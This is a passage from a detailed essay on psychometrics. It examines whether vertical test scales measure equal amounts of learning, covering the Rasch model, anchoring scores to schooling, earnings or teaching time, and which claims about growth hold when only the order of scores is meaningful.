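Michell also saw a paradox in how the Rasch model obtains its intervals. Emma, Frank and Grace, again with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 logits, answer two items with difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. Under the Rasch model, the difference in difficulty between the items offsets both Frank's lead over Emma and Grace's lead over Frank, so the two gaps are equal.

If pupils answered without error, they would always pass items below their ability and always fail items above it. Emma would fail both items, Frank would pass only the easier one, and Grace would pass both. The results would be the same whether Grace's ability were 0.6 or 60. Adding items would order the pupils more finely among the items, but the distances between the items would still be unknown.

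Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the same case, known as a Guttman scale. Answers that fit the scale perfectly yield only an order, while imperfect answers that follow the Rasch model yield intervals. The intervals therefore seem to come from the errors, which is odd because making a ruler more accurate does not remove its units.

They reply that hardly any psychological test produces perfect patterns, so a usable theory must include chance. Probabilistic models were developed to handle measurement error, not to get equal intervals without evidence for them. In some of these models, the underlying variable is a set of separate classes of people, not a quantity.

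That explains why the models are probabilistic but does not fully remove the paradox. In the Rasch model, the size of a difference in ability depends on how much it changes people's chances of success. If answers to hard items are more erratic for reasons unrelated to the amount of achievement involved, a given difference in achievement will change the chances of success less on those items and so will equal fewer logits. The size of a logit, like that of Fechner's just noticeable difference, therefore depends on how inconsistent people are.

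The gas in the standard example of conjoint measurement avoids this problem. Its volume would vary continuously even if every instrument were perfect, so the trade-off between temperature and pressure does not depend on error. A test item scored right or wrong does not vary in this way. In the Lexile discussion, the psychologist Paul Barrett argued that researchers should have left out the Rasch model and looked directly for a mathematical relation between comprehension and features of the text, such as word frequency and sentence length. With a continuous outcome, the intervals would at least not depend on how erratic pupils are.

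### When what pupils learn changes in kind

Yen's doubt in 1986 that a correct scale exists was more fundamental than a concern about sampling error or the choice of model. If naming letters and understanding a passage are different accomplishments rather than different amounts of one ability, there may be no correct scale to find.

Things that differ in kind can still be measured on a single scale. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, but physicists can compare them on one temperature scale because thermometers and the laws of heat work across the changes. For reading, comparable evidence would come from giving pupils across the whole range items from the whole range, and finding that the same swaps of items offset the same gaps between pupils.

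That evidence is hardest to get where Yen's doubt is strongest. Almost every ninth grader can name the letters, and almost no kindergartner can explain a difficult passage. Answers at these extremes are close to the error-free case, in which we can learn only who is ahead from the data. The distance on the scale between these two skills then depends entirely on intermediate pupils and items, and on the assumption that all the items measure the same thing.

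In *Using Learning Progressions to Design Vertical Scales that Support Coherent Inferences*, Briggs and Peck (2015) take the idea that there is no right answer to its extreme. A state could then apply any nonlinear transformation to its scale and choose the picture of growth its officials liked best, since nobody could say that another was more accurate. They also report that, as of 2009, 21 states had vertical scales covering grades 3 to 8, but an earlier review had found no evidence that any of them used the scales to say how much pupils, schools or the state had grown in absolute terms.

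Briggs and Peck agree with part of Yen's objection. They call growth in "mathematics" incoherent because mathematics is a subject, not an attribute that a pupil has more or less of. They still support vertical scales, but propose basing the tests on a learning progression, a hypothesis about how particular knowledge and skills build on one another. Their example is reasoning about proportions. A narrower attribute is more likely to be a single quantity, and the hypothesis specifies in advance what should grow. The resulting scale would still have to pass the cancellation checks, and it would not measure growth in mathematics as a whole.

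Briggs (2013) describes the disagreement as one between two views of measurement. On the metaphorical view, which is more common, a vertical scale is like a ruler in some respects, and nobody has to show that achievement is a quantity. On the classical view, measuring means finding the amount of a quantity that exists independently of the scale, so a claim to measure growth can be false. Briggs objects that the metaphorical view currently offers no objective way to tell whether a vertical scale has equal intervals, whereas the classical view lets researchers test this with the conditions of conjoint measurement.

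In *Treating the pathology?* (2013), a message to other measurement specialists, Briggs said that criticism from Michell and others had motivated both this article and Domingue's. He considered neither a revolutionary breakthrough, but hoped that their appearance in two mainstream journals would make it easier to publish more such tests.

A publisher who treats a scale as a metaphor can defend it as a convenient summary, but cannot also present equal growth at different levels as a discovery about children. NWEA makes a claim of the classical kind when it says that a gain from 150 to 151 is the same amount of learning as a gain from 250 to 251. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the trade-offs between pupils and items are consistent from 150 to 251, and a reason to think that these trade-offs measure the amount learned.

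## Can something outside the test fix the units?

Researchers can try to fix the spacing of a vertical scale by relating scores to something that already has units, such as years of schooling, dollars or hours of teaching. This method, called anchoring, can produce a scale with equal units, but they are equal amounts of schooling, money or time. Different anchors also put different distances between the same pupils. Some anchors determine in advance whether average growth slows down on the scale, so researchers can't use them to test whether it does.

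### Two sound measures of the same workers

Ballou explains how two good scales can disagree with the example of a firm that has 30 workers and 30 machines. The workers rotate among the machines, and the firm records only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that these outputs meet the conditions for an additive scale, and gives each worker a productivity score on that basis. Later, a production engineer spends a week on the shop floor with a stopwatch and discovers a simple rule:

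output = share of time the worker works × share of time the machine runs

The workers differ in no other way, so the engineer proposes the share of time worked as the measure of productivity.

Suppose Rosa works 25 percent of the time, Sam 50 percent and Tara 100 percent. On the engineer's scale, Tara's lead over Sam is twice as large as Sam's lead over Rosa. On the theorist's scale the two leads are equal, because the theorist's score is the natural logarithm of the engineer's, and each doubling adds 0.69. The theorist can justify this by pointing out that moving the worker who is ahead from a machine that runs 80 percent of the time to one that runs 40 percent exactly cancels either lead. The engineer can justify the other scale by pointing to the minutes on the stopwatch.

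Both are interval scales, but of different properties, and Ballou leaves it to the firm to decide which property matters.

The Rasch model has the same structure as the factory example, with odds in place of the engineer's scale and logits in place of the theorist's. Students' answers alone cannot show whether odds or logits measure learning better. The engineer had a reason to prefer one scale only because the stopwatch supplied new information.

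Many people seem to have such outside information in mind when they think about achievement. Under the Rasch model, mastering Ballou's easy and hard sets of items takes equal amounts of mathematics, but few people in his poll accepted this. Those who thought about how long a student would need were in effect anchoring the scale to study time. Ballou mentions other possible anchors, such as the teacher's effort and how many other problems a pupil can tackle after mastering the item.

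When a scale is anchored to an outside outcome, the spacing of its units depends on the curve that relates scores to that outcome. Ballou quotes an example from the sociologist Meredith Phillips. If years of schooling rise in a straight line with test scores, a 50-point gain is worth the same anywhere on the scale. If schooling instead rises with the logarithm of the score, going from 200 to 250 is worth almost twice as much as going from 400 to 450. Phillips called this solution "very unsatisfactory" because the curve undoubtedly differs from one outcome to another.

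### Later schooling

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average number of years of school eventually completed by pupils who had that score in that grade. In their illustration, a score of 11 might become 10.6 years and a score of 12 might become 10.8. The test maker's spacing no longer matters, because any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order would give the same averages.

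Luck in test scores makes this method understate differences between groups. Some pupils with high scores guessed well or had a good day, so the average later schooling of high scorers is closer to the general average than it would be if scores measured achievement exactly. Bond and Lang used each pupil's previous test to estimate the size of this effect and correct for it. Before the correction, the gap between Black and white pupils seemed to grow rapidly in the early school years. After the correction, it was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of predicted schooling in reading and close to a full year in math.

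Using this unit means assuming that every year of schooling is worth the same, whether it is the last year of high school or the last year of college. The value the scale gives to early achievement also includes the effects of whatever usually follows from it. For example, if schools place weak readers in slower classes and this shortens their education, the effect of those classes becomes part of the value of a low reading score.

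Bond and Lang note that the average score on this scale cannot change from grade to grade, which is a more basic obstacle to using it to study whether growth slows. If a group of children will eventually complete 13 years of school on average, their average predicted schooling is 13 years in both kindergarten and seventh grade, even though they have learned to read in between. A child's score rises only if she is now doing better than her earlier results predicted. The scale can still compare pupils within a grade.

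A single curve for all grades would not solve this. A third grader who scores at the fifth-grade average is far ahead of her classmates and will probably stay in school longer than a fifth grader with the same score. The same score on a vertical scale therefore predicts different amounts of schooling at different ages, and an analyst would have to decide which age to use.

### Earnings, one question at a time

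Economists can anchor test scores to adult outcomes such as income. Nielsen (2025), in *The Income–Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality*, used the lifetime income and school completion of young Americans tested in 1980 to put values on test scores, then applied those values to the change in scores between 1980 and 1997. The score gap between youth from rich and poor households narrowed by an amount worth $30,000 to $50,000 in lifetime income, and 2 to 5 percentage points in high school and college completion rates. This assumes that a given score was worth as much to the later group as to the earlier one.

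A newer method values individual questions instead of whole scores. *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez, 2026) links about a billion test answers to pupils' adult earnings. The answers come from roughly 12 million pupils and cover more than 3,500 questions from state tests in Texas. The paper gives each question a "price", the expected difference in later wages between pupils who answer it correctly and pupils who do not, when their other answers are the same. A pupil's new score is the sum of the prices of the questions she answered correctly.

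Even before this adjustment for other answers, the questions differed widely. For some questions, eighth graders who answered correctly in 1996 later earned about 10 percent more than those who did not, while for others the difference was over 50 percent. The gaps between white pupils and Black or Hispanic pupils were about 45 percent larger on the earnings scale than on the conventional scale. The earnings scale also ranked pupils differently. Among pupils whose conventional scores were in the same twentieth of the distribution, 90 percent of the earnings-based scores often spanned more than two standard deviations.

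The new scale changes the order of pupils as well as the distances between them. In Ballou's factory, the theorist and the engineer ranked the workers identically and disagreed only about the distances between them. In Texas, a pupil can be ahead of another on the conventional scale and behind on the earnings scale. Moreno-Medina and colleagues accept this because, in their framework, each outcome defines its own achievement scale.

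Earnings also don't determine a unit until an analyst chooses how to count them. The Texas prices are in logarithms of wages, so a rise from $10 to $11 an hour counts the same as a rise from $30 to $33. In dollars, the second rise is three times as large. Choosing between log wages and dollars is like choosing between logits and odds.

Prices also depend on the labor market. Procedural and spatial skills in mathematics had the highest prices, and skills more exposed to automation, by a definition that predates generative AI, tended to have higher prices. If employers stopped paying for those skills, the units of the scale would change even if pupils learned the same things as before. A high price also does not show that teaching the skill would raise a pupil's earnings, because the price is only a prediction from the answers pupils gave.

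### Is a standard deviation worth more in later grades?

Researchers often express growth in standard deviations, assuming that a standard deviation is the same amount of achievement in every grade. *The Variance of Achievement Increases During Childhood* (Nielsen, 2023), a conference draft, challenges this assumption. It uses an American survey that tested participants in math and reading every two years between the ages of 5 and 14. For each pair of neighboring grades, Nielsen used the answers to individual questions to predict later schooling and income, corrected for measurement error, and calculated how widely the predictions varied.

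The spread of scores was wider in grades 7 and 8 than in pre-kindergarten and kindergarten. It was about 1.5 times as wide when measured by college completion or years of schooling, about 3 times by income at age 25, and about 5 times by wages at 25. A standard deviation in middle school therefore corresponds to a wage difference about five times as large as a standard deviation in kindergarten does.

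These figures would greatly change the growth curve if we could use them as conversion rates. Nielsen cites an estimate that yearly growth, in standard deviations, is three times as large in kindergarten as in middle school. The table shows middle-school growth multiplied by the value of a standard deviation on each scale.

| Outcome used as the anchor | Value of a later standard deviation relative to an early one | Middle-school growth relative to kindergarten growth |
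|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.33 |
| College completion or years of schooling | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Income at 25 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Wages at 25 | 5 | 1.7 |

The slowdown shrinks with the first anchor, disappears with the second and becomes an acceleration with the third, but the calculation is not valid. Like Bond and Lang, Nielsen measures how far apart pupils of the same grade are. The average prediction need not rise as children learn, so average growth on the scale is zero and the scale cannot be used to measure the size of a year's growth.

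Better prediction may also explain the wider spread. Forecasts usually vary more as the event gets closer. A weather forecast ten days ahead stays near the seasonal average, while tomorrow's forecast can be far from it, although the weather itself is no more variable. Similarly, a child's answers at 13 may predict her income at 25 better than her answers at 5 did. The predicted incomes would then be further apart even if differences in knowledge had stayed the same.

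One of Nielsen's anchors, the child's next test score, avoids this problem because it is always two years away. When he used children's answers to predict that score, the spread of the predictions still grew by about 55 percent between kindergarten and grades 5 and 6. But the later scores were standardized by age, so they had the same spread at every age. The wider spread of predictions therefore shows that children's relative positions become easier to predict, which is again different from a growing spread of knowledge.

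The results also depend on valuing each question separately. When Nielsen anchored whole test scores, as Bond and Lang had done, the spread still increased for the schooling outcomes but showed no clear trend for income from third grade on. For income, then, most of the change comes from weighting the questions differently, and respacing the existing scores would not reproduce it.

The draft gives a good reason not to compare effects in standard deviations across ages. Nielsen repeated a well-known analysis of how family income affects children's math scores. In ordinary standardized scores, an extra $1,000 seemed to help children under 12 more than older ones (0.107 standard deviations against 0.037). In predicted college completion, it seemed to help the older children more (2.7 percentage points against 0.8). The estimates are imprecise, but changing the unit reversed the comparison. It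 is still unclear whether the average child learns less each year.

### Teaching time

An anchor can also be something that came before the gain. Ballou considers measuring a gain by the teaching it took to produce. Two gains of five points would count as equal if they required the same inputs, but if one required more, the teacher who produced it would deserve more credit.

Hours are difficult to use in practice because they are only one input. Counting them would treat an hour with a gifted teacher as equal to an hour with a poor one, though the gifted teacher provides more teaching. Ballou points out that a clear explanation or the ability to inspire students is at least as hard to quantify as achievement, and that the inputs researchers can easily measure predict results poorly.

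A unit based on time also fixes the answer to the question about growth. If the unit is what a typical pupil learns in a school year, the typical pupil gains one unit every year, as with grade equivalents. If yearly growth in standard deviations is a third as large in middle school as in kindergarten, a program that adds a tenth of a standard deviation is worth three times as many "months of school" in middle school. This conversion is useful for telling a school how much time a program might save, but it cannot show whether pupils learn less in a month when they are older.

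Such a scale would also change how much strong pupils appear to learn compared with weak ones. Ballou took the math scores of 98,760 pupils in grades 2 to 8 in a southern state and rescaled them so that the median pupil gained nearly the same number of points each year. On the original scale, a pupil at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as many points as a pupil at the 10th percentile for both to keep their rank between second and third grade. On the new scale, the ratio was 7.9. Between third and fourth grade, it was 1.34 on the original scale and 3.95 on the new one.

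Time can also measure the length of a task instead of the teaching it requires, as in the time horizon that the research organization METR calculates for AI systems.

### Text difficulty and learning progressions

A scale's spacing can also be based on the content of the tasks. On the Lexile scale, which rates texts by features such as word frequency and sentence length, a reader who gains 100 points can read texts 100 points harder with the same success.

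This gives the points a practical meaning, but features of the prose do not determine which steps in difficulty are equal. Going from 5-word to 10-word sentences is the same step as going from 10 to 15 if we count words, but the same as going from 10 to 20 if we count doublings. The Lexile scale relates the features to readers' success through the Rasch model, so its spacing still depends on logits. Tests of whether reader ability and text difficulty trade off consistently have given conflicting results.

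Briggs and Peck propose learning progressions partly because the content of a subject changes from grade to grade. In the Common Core, a set of American curriculum standards, geometry is the only area of mathematics that appears in every grade from 3 to 8. A child may therefore be improving at different things between grades 4 and 5 than between grades 5 and 6.

Their progression for proportional reasoning has seven levels. At the lowest, a child learns to share a collection of objects fairly. At level 5, she can divide four pounds of feed among ten chickens, explain why each gets four-tenths of a pound, and justify more than one way of solving the problem. At the highest level, intended for the end of grade 8, she can use the slope of a line as a rate of change. The first five levels build on earlier work that included interviews with 52 children, so some evidence supports the order.

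But levels are not units, and Briggs and Peck expect that further research may add levels or merge existing ones. If researchers split level 5 in two, a child who passed through it would gain an extra level without having learned any more. Briggs and Peck would build the scale by writing items for each level, giving overlapping sets to different grades and linking the results in the usual way, not by counting levels. They say this approach does not guarantee equal intervals.

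With this approach, if growth in proportional reasoning fell by half from one year to the next, a change of subject would be a less likely cause, but unequal units would still be possible. The progression may also make it easier to test for equal intervals, because its designers decide in advance what should make an item harder, such as the numbers of objects and people in a sharing problem.

### Bits of information

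Wallmark and Wiberg take their unit from information theory. The uncertainty about whether a pupil will answer an item correctly, in bits, is

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

where P is her chance of success. It is zero if she is certain to fail or certain to succeed, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when P is 0.5. As ability rises from the bottom of the scale to the top, the uncertainty about an item rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Wallmark and Wiberg add up these changes, counting rises and falls alike, so an item without guessing contributes 2 bits in total. A pupil who has passed the peak and gone 0.28 bits down the other side has 1.28 bits on that item. Her score on the test is the sum over all the items.

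They argue that this is a ratio scale, with a true zero and a fixed unit. It does remove one arbitrary choice. They analyzed a Swedish mathematics test twice, with different assumptions about how ability is distributed. The variance of ability was 1.06 in one analysis and 1.55 in the other, but the distributions of bit scores were much more similar.

However, the unit measures uncertainty about the items, so the spacing changes if the items do. In the earlier example, Anna's ability rises from −1 to 0 logits and Ben's from 1 to 2. On Rasch items of difficulty 1.5, Anna gains 0.30 bits per item and Ben 0.09. On items of difficulty −0.5, Anna gains 0.09 and Ben 0.30. Which of them grew more depends on the test, as it did with percent correct.

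The first of these results is also odd because Ben gains few bits even though his chance of success on the harder items rises from 38 to 62 percent, the largest improvement that one logit can produce. This is because his answers are almost equally uncertain before and after. Anna's chance rises only from 8 to 18 percent, but her answers become much less predictable. So there is little reason to use bits to measure how much Anna and Ben learned.

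Wallmark and Wiberg can compare groups that took different tests by calculating bits from only the items the tests share. This puts all the groups on the same scale, but the choice of shared items then determines how that scale is spaced.

### From ignorance to mastery

Choi anchors both ends of the scale to a set of tasks. A person who scores 0 would fail all of them, and a person who scores 1 would succeed at all of them. A score of 0.62 would then mean 62 percent of mastery.

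Choi looked for signs that this scale measures better than ordinary IRT in three simulations and found none. In the first, the test was too easy for strong pupils, and the new model separated them no better than IRT did, because pupils who answer everything correctly give identical data. The second tested whether the scores of 200 people stayed the same when the population around them became more able and the analyst estimated the items again. Their scores shifted by 71 percent of the spread of scores with IRT and by 69 percent with the new model. In the third, which followed 1,500 learners over four occasions, both models recovered individual gains about equally well.

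The second result undermines the anchor itself. Choi found that the scale changes with the population but barely changes with the tasks, whereas a scale that took its meaning from the tasks should do the reverse. Replacing the 40 items with only the easier or only the harder half moved the scores by at most 1.5 percent of their spread. This happens because the analysis assumes in advance how scores are distributed between 0 and 1, and adjusts the difficulty of the items to fit. A score of 0.62 therefore means 62 percent of mastery only relative to the people whose answers the analyst used to set up the scale. Keeping the item values fixed for later groups would make their scores comparable, but the scale would still depend on that original group.

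The distance between two scores within the scale's ends is not a share of the tasks either. On five questions from an American law school admission test, Choi's model predicts 55 percent correct answers at a score of 0.20 and 78 percent at 0.50. Going from 0.20 to 0.50 therefore adds 23 percentage points, while going from 0.50 to full mastery at 1 adds only 22. Choi compares this to early thermometers, whose makers had agreed on two fixed points, but whose reading halfway between them depended on the substance in the tube. On Choi's scale, the scores between the ends depend on how the difficulties of the tasks are distributed.

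### When anchors disagree

An anchor would be more convincing as a measure of achievement in general if several unrelated anchors gave nearly the same spacing, but the available evidence suggests that they don't. Nielsen (2019), in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality*, examined 105 math and reading questions from a military entrance test that a national sample of young Americans took. How well a question predicted college completion was essentially unrelated to how well it predicted high school completion.

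The questions that best predicted finishing high school tended to be easy, and those that best predicted finishing college tended to be hard. This suggests that a high school anchor would give more weight to gains at the bottom of the scale, making the slowdown in growth look steeper, while a college anchor would give more weight to gains at the top, making it look milder. This is only suggestive, because few clear links with difficulty remained when Nielsen considered all the questions together. But the choice of anchor clearly affected comparisons between groups. The gap between white and Black youth was larger than on the conventional scale when he used wages or lifetime earnings, but the math gap was 0.2 standard deviations smaller when he used college completion.

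Two analyses can use the same outcome and still give different answers. Bond and Lang found that the gap in predicted schooling stayed roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. In a 2023 draft, Nielsen valued each question separately and found that the corresponding gap grew by 78 percent between kindergarten and the end of middle school.

These results can differ without contradicting each other, because each anchor compares the scale's units with a different outcome. Twenty points can correspond to the same difference in earnings at both ends of a scale and still take twice as much teaching at the top. Anyone who uses one of these outcomes to determine how much mathematics a child has learned must first explain why it is the right measure of the amount learned.

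Ballou adds that anchoring a scale to adult earnings is slow, because each new test needs its own curve and the pupils who take it may not have adult earnings for decades. He also objects to using such scales to judge teachers. Someone would have to decide how much an extra dollar is worth to each pupil, and how many dollars an appreciation of great literature is worth. He thinks schools should give pupils knowledge and skills to use as they choose, so a teacher's success should not depend on the market value of what the pupils choose. This objection has less force for a researcher who only wants to know which pupils are likely to earn more, since a scale in dollars has the right units for that purpose.

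## Which conclusions about growth hold if only order is meaningful?

No outside anchor has settled how a vertical scale should be spaced, but some claims about growth are true whether or not the units are equal, because they hold under every rescaling that preserves the order of scores. Other claims, such as that a child's growth is slowing, are true on some scales and false on others.

| Claim | Does it survive every order-preserving rescaling? |
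|---|---|
| Paula is ahead of John | Yes |
| Paula has improved since last year | Yes |
| Group A has a higher average than group B | Only if A's whole distribution lies higher |
| Paula went from 400 to 420 faster than John did | Yes |
| Paula gained more in going from 400 to 420 than John did in going from 600 to 620 | No |
| Paula's growth is slowing down | No |
| Paula's growth suddenly doubled in speed in March | Yes, unless the rescaling has a kink at the score she had reached |

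These conclusions assume that the order is right. If a linking error puts fourth graders too far above third graders, even the claim that a child has improved could be wrong.

### Comparing scores and averages

The first two claims follow from the definition of an order-preserving rescaling g. If Paula's score is higher than John's, g(Paula's score) is higher than g(John's score). If her score is higher this year than last year, her rescaled score is too.

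Conclusions about averages are less secure. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives an example from the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch which. Three minerals with hardness 2, 3 and 4 have the same average hardness as three minerals with hardness 3. If we square the numbers, the first group has the higher average (9.67 against 9). If we take square roots, the second group does (1.73 against 1.72).

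If one group's whole distribution lies higher, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance, that group has the higher average under any rescaling that preserves order. Suppose two classes of equal size line up from the lowest score to the highest, and each pupil in class A scores higher than the pupil in the same position in class B. The rescaling keeps every pair in order, so class A still has the higher average.

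If the distributions cross, a rescaling can reverse which group has the higher average. Suppose 30 percent of class A and 25 percent of class B score 400 or below. We can stretch the part of the scale just above 400 until it takes up almost the whole length. If the new scale runs from 0 to 1, each class's average is then close to the share of its pupils who score above 400, which is 0.70 for class A and 0.75 for class B. Class B now has the higher average, whatever the original averages were.

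The blog post *Ordinal data* (2025) gives a medical example of the problem. A death is worse than a heart attack, but that ranking doesn't determine whether one death is worse than two heart attacks, or ten. Similarly, when the distributions cross, we have to decide how many small gains make up for one large loss before we can compare averages.

### Comparing speeds over the same stretch

Suppose Paula takes 6 months to go from 400 to 420, and John takes 12. If an order-preserving function g rescales the test, both still cover the same distance, g(420) − g(400), in the same times as before. Paula's average speed over that stretch is therefore twice John's on every scale.

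We can compare strong and weak pupils without assuming equal units by measuring how long each takes to get from one score to another. In Briggs's simulation, the average pupil takes a year to go from 0.8 logits in grade 4 to 1.4 in grade 5. If both pupils progress evenly between yearly tests, a classmate who is always 0.4 logits ahead reaches 0.8 halfway between the grade 3 and grade 4 tests, and 1.4 a third of the way from the grade 4 test to the grade 5 test. She therefore covers the same stretch in 10 months. The two pupils gain the same amount every year in logits, while the stronger one gains more in grade equivalents, but she covers this stretch faster on both scales.

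We can also tell from order alone which of two gains is larger if one contains the other. A child who goes from 400 to 430 has gained more than one who goes from 410 to 420 in the same time, because the first child covered everything the second did and more. But if one child goes from 400 to 420 and another from 600 to 620, a rescaling can make either gain larger by stretching that part of the scale.

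Schools could use this to compare cohorts. If children now take 14 months to cover a stretch that took children 12 months a decade ago, learning in that part of the subject has slowed, whichever scale is used. A single child who never falls back covers each stretch only once, so her earlier and later growth can't be compared this way.

### Why one growth curve cannot show acceleration

Let s(t) be a learner's score at time t, and suppose it rises without pausing or falling back. The learner then reaches each score at exactly one time. We can use that time as the new score, so that g is the inverse of the growth curve:

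g(s(t)) = t

If a new scale replaces each score with the time when the learner reached it, the learner gains one unit per unit of time, so growth is a straight line. The new scale preserves the order of scores because the learner reached the higher ones later.

For example, the average pupil in Briggs's simulation scores 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 logits at yearly intervals. These scores lie exactly on the curve s(t) = 0.9t − 0.1t². Its inverse is

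g(θ) = 4.5 − √(20.25 − 10θ)

which turns the four scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3. Grade equivalents use the same device, with the median pupil as the learner. We can also give growth any other rising shape by applying a further increasing function to the new scores.

Calculus shows what decides the matter. Write s′ for the learner's speed on the old scale and s″ for the rate at which that speed changes. On the new scale, the speed is g′(s)s′, and its rate of change is

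g″(s)s′² + g′(s)s″

The second term has the same sign as s″, because g′ is positive. The first term has the same sign as g″, which is positive if the rescaling stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom. The first term can then outweigh a slowdown. On the odds scale, g(θ) = exp(θ) and the sum of the two terms is exp(θ) × (s′² + s″). For Briggs's average pupil, this sum is positive until about a quarter of a year after the grade 5 test and negative after that. The pupil's growth therefore slows throughout in logits, but in odds it first speeds up and then slows down.

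Comparing two learners can show that one slowed down relative to the other, but not which of them changed speed. Suppose the average pupil takes a year to cover each of two successive stretches, while Leo takes 9 months over the first and 15 over the second. On a scale where the average pupil's growth is steady, the two stretches are equally long, so Leo has slowed down. On a scale where Leo's growth is steady, the second stretch is longer, so the average pupil has sped up. Leo's speed falls relative to the average pupil's on every scale, so no scale makes both of them steady.

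### Sudden breaks

There is one exception to the rule that a single curve cannot show acceleration. Suppose a girl gains 2 points a month until she starts with a tutor, at a score of 440, and 4 points a month from then on. Just before and just after the change, her score is practically the same, so a smooth rescaling multiplies both speeds by the same number, g′(440). The ratio is

[g′(440) × 4] / [g′(440) × 2] = 2

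If g′(440) is finite and nonzero, her speed doubles at that moment on every smooth scale, even though her growth may then slow down on one scale and speed up on another.

The girl's speed doubles at 440, but a rescaling with a kink there can remove the break. If the new scale makes each original point just above 440 half as long as one just below it, her speed is the same before and after. A kink in the original scale could also have created the break, so the doubling is evidence about the girl only if the original scale has no kink at 440.

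Other pupils' scores can help show whether the scale caused a pupil's apparent speed-up. If many pupils speed up at 440, on different dates, the likely cause is the scale. If pupils at many different scores speed up on the same date, a kink in the scale at one score cannot explain it. A rescaling with a kink at each of those scores could remove all these speed-ups, but it would create new breaks in growth for pupils who pass the same scores on other dates. Analysts have reported a speed-up of this kind in indices of AI capability in 2024.

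In practice, the result needs frequent measurements. A smooth rescaling can bend so sharply over a few points that it looks like a kink, and one test a year is too few to tell the two apart. Gentler rescalings are less of a concern. With Lord's cubic, for example, the length of a unit grows by about 4 percent between 0 and 0.1 logits, so if a pupil's growth rate doubled over that stretch, it would rise by a factor of about 2.08 on Lord's scale.

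### How much does mild rescaling matter?

A rescaling that puts nearly the whole length of the scale just above 400 is hardly plausible. Many researchers therefore treat scores as having equal units, arguing that only "the most grotesque transformations" would change their results. Ballou tested this defense with the rescaling that made the median pupil's yearly math gains in a southern state nearly equal.

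A quadratic function was enough to keep each median gain within half a point of a common target, and leaving out grades 7 and 8 gave essentially the same curve. The function departs only modestly from a straight line when plotted through the median scores. The table gives the gain that a pupil at the 90th percentile needs to keep that rank in the next grade, divided by the gain that a pupil at the 10th percentile needs. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more the rescaling stretches a point for the stronger pupil than for the weaker one.

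| Grades | Original scale | Rescaled | Relative length of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 | 8.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.34 | 3.95 | 2.9 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.23 | 2.87 | 2.3 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 | 2.2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.62 | 3.50 | 2.2 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 | 2.1 |

The first row is an extreme case because the quadratic is nearly flat at the bottom of the scale, which shrinks the gains of weak second graders almost to nothing. Few people would call the quadratic mild there. From grade 4 on, it makes a point only a little more than twice as long for the stronger pupil as for the weaker one, but that still doubles the stronger pupil's relative growth.

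Economists have found similar effects in test-score gaps between groups. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, searched for rescalings that would make the reading gap between white and Black children grow as little or as much as possible, and for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. They used two American surveys. The CNLSY follows the children of women from an earlier survey of young people, and the ECLS-K follows a national sample of children who entered kindergarten in 1998. The table gives the gap in kindergarten and in third grade, in standard deviations.

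| Scale | CNLSY | ECLS-K |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Least growth in the gap | 0.24 to 0.06 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Most growth in the gap | 0.12 to 0.64 | 0.11 to 0.75 |
| Best prediction | 0.24 to 0.19 | 0.50 to 0.73 |

In the CNLSY, the two extreme scales have long flat stretches and a few large jumps, so most people would find the range they give implausibly wide. The best-predicting scale is smoother, but the gap still shrinks slightly on it instead of more than doubling. This does not show that the gap really shrank. The new scale raised the correlation between a vocabulary test at age 3 and the kindergarten reading test only from 0.32 to 0.35, which is weak evidence for preferring it to the published one. About 18 percent of third graders also scored above the highest kindergarten score, a range that the data used to choose the scale don't cover.

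Von Hippel and Hamrock (2019) found that gaps seem to grow faster on scales whose scores spread out with age. After removing this and other artifacts, they concluded that gaps form mainly before children start school, and that most grow little afterwards.

In the preliminary paper *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, Nielsen (2015) asked how far a scale would have to be from the true scale to reverse the direction of an achievement gap. The data came from American pupils aged 15 to 17 in four surveys. Nielsen put both scales on a range from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between them as their largest difference at any score. For some gaps at a single time, no rescaling could reverse the direction. Reversing the reading gap between white and Black youth in a 1997 survey required the scales to differ by at least 2 standard deviations at some score.

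Changes in gaps were much easier to reverse. Between 1990 and 2002, the reading gap between rich and poor youth grew slightly on the published scale, but a difference between scales of about 0.15 standard deviations was enough to reverse this. The change in the gap between white and Black pupils over the same years was harder to reverse, requiring a distance of about 0.29 on the 0-to-1 range, compared with 0.04 for the income gap in reading.

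Measuring a gap at a single time means comparing two distributions, and one often lies wholly above the other. Measuring a change in a gap means comparing two differences that may lie on different parts of the scale. Nielsen notes that a gap has certainly narrowed if the higher group's distribution has moved down and the lower group's has moved up. This rarely happens as children grow up, because both groups move up. If Paula goes from 400 to 420 while John goes from 600 to 610, the gap between them narrows by 10 points, but a rescaling could make it widen.

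### Methods that use only ranks

Researchers who don't trust the spacing between scores can use only their order. Ballou suggests rating teachers with a statistic called Somers' d. An analyst compares each of a teacher's pupils with every pupil elsewhere in the district who had a similar score the year before. Each comparison counts as +1 if the teacher's pupil now scores higher, −1 if the other pupil does, and 0 for a tie. The teacher's rating is the average of these values.

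Ballou rated 237 fifth-grade math teachers using Somers' d and also with an ordinary regression on their pupils' scores. Of the 59 teachers in the top quarter by one method, 47 were also in the top quarter by the other. A tenth of the teachers had ranks that differed by 45 places or more, and three were in the top quarter by one method and the bottom quarter by the other. Unequal units may not be the main reason for these differences. Somers' d counts how many pupils are ahead but not by how much, so it favors a teacher who helps many pupils a little over one who helps a few a lot.

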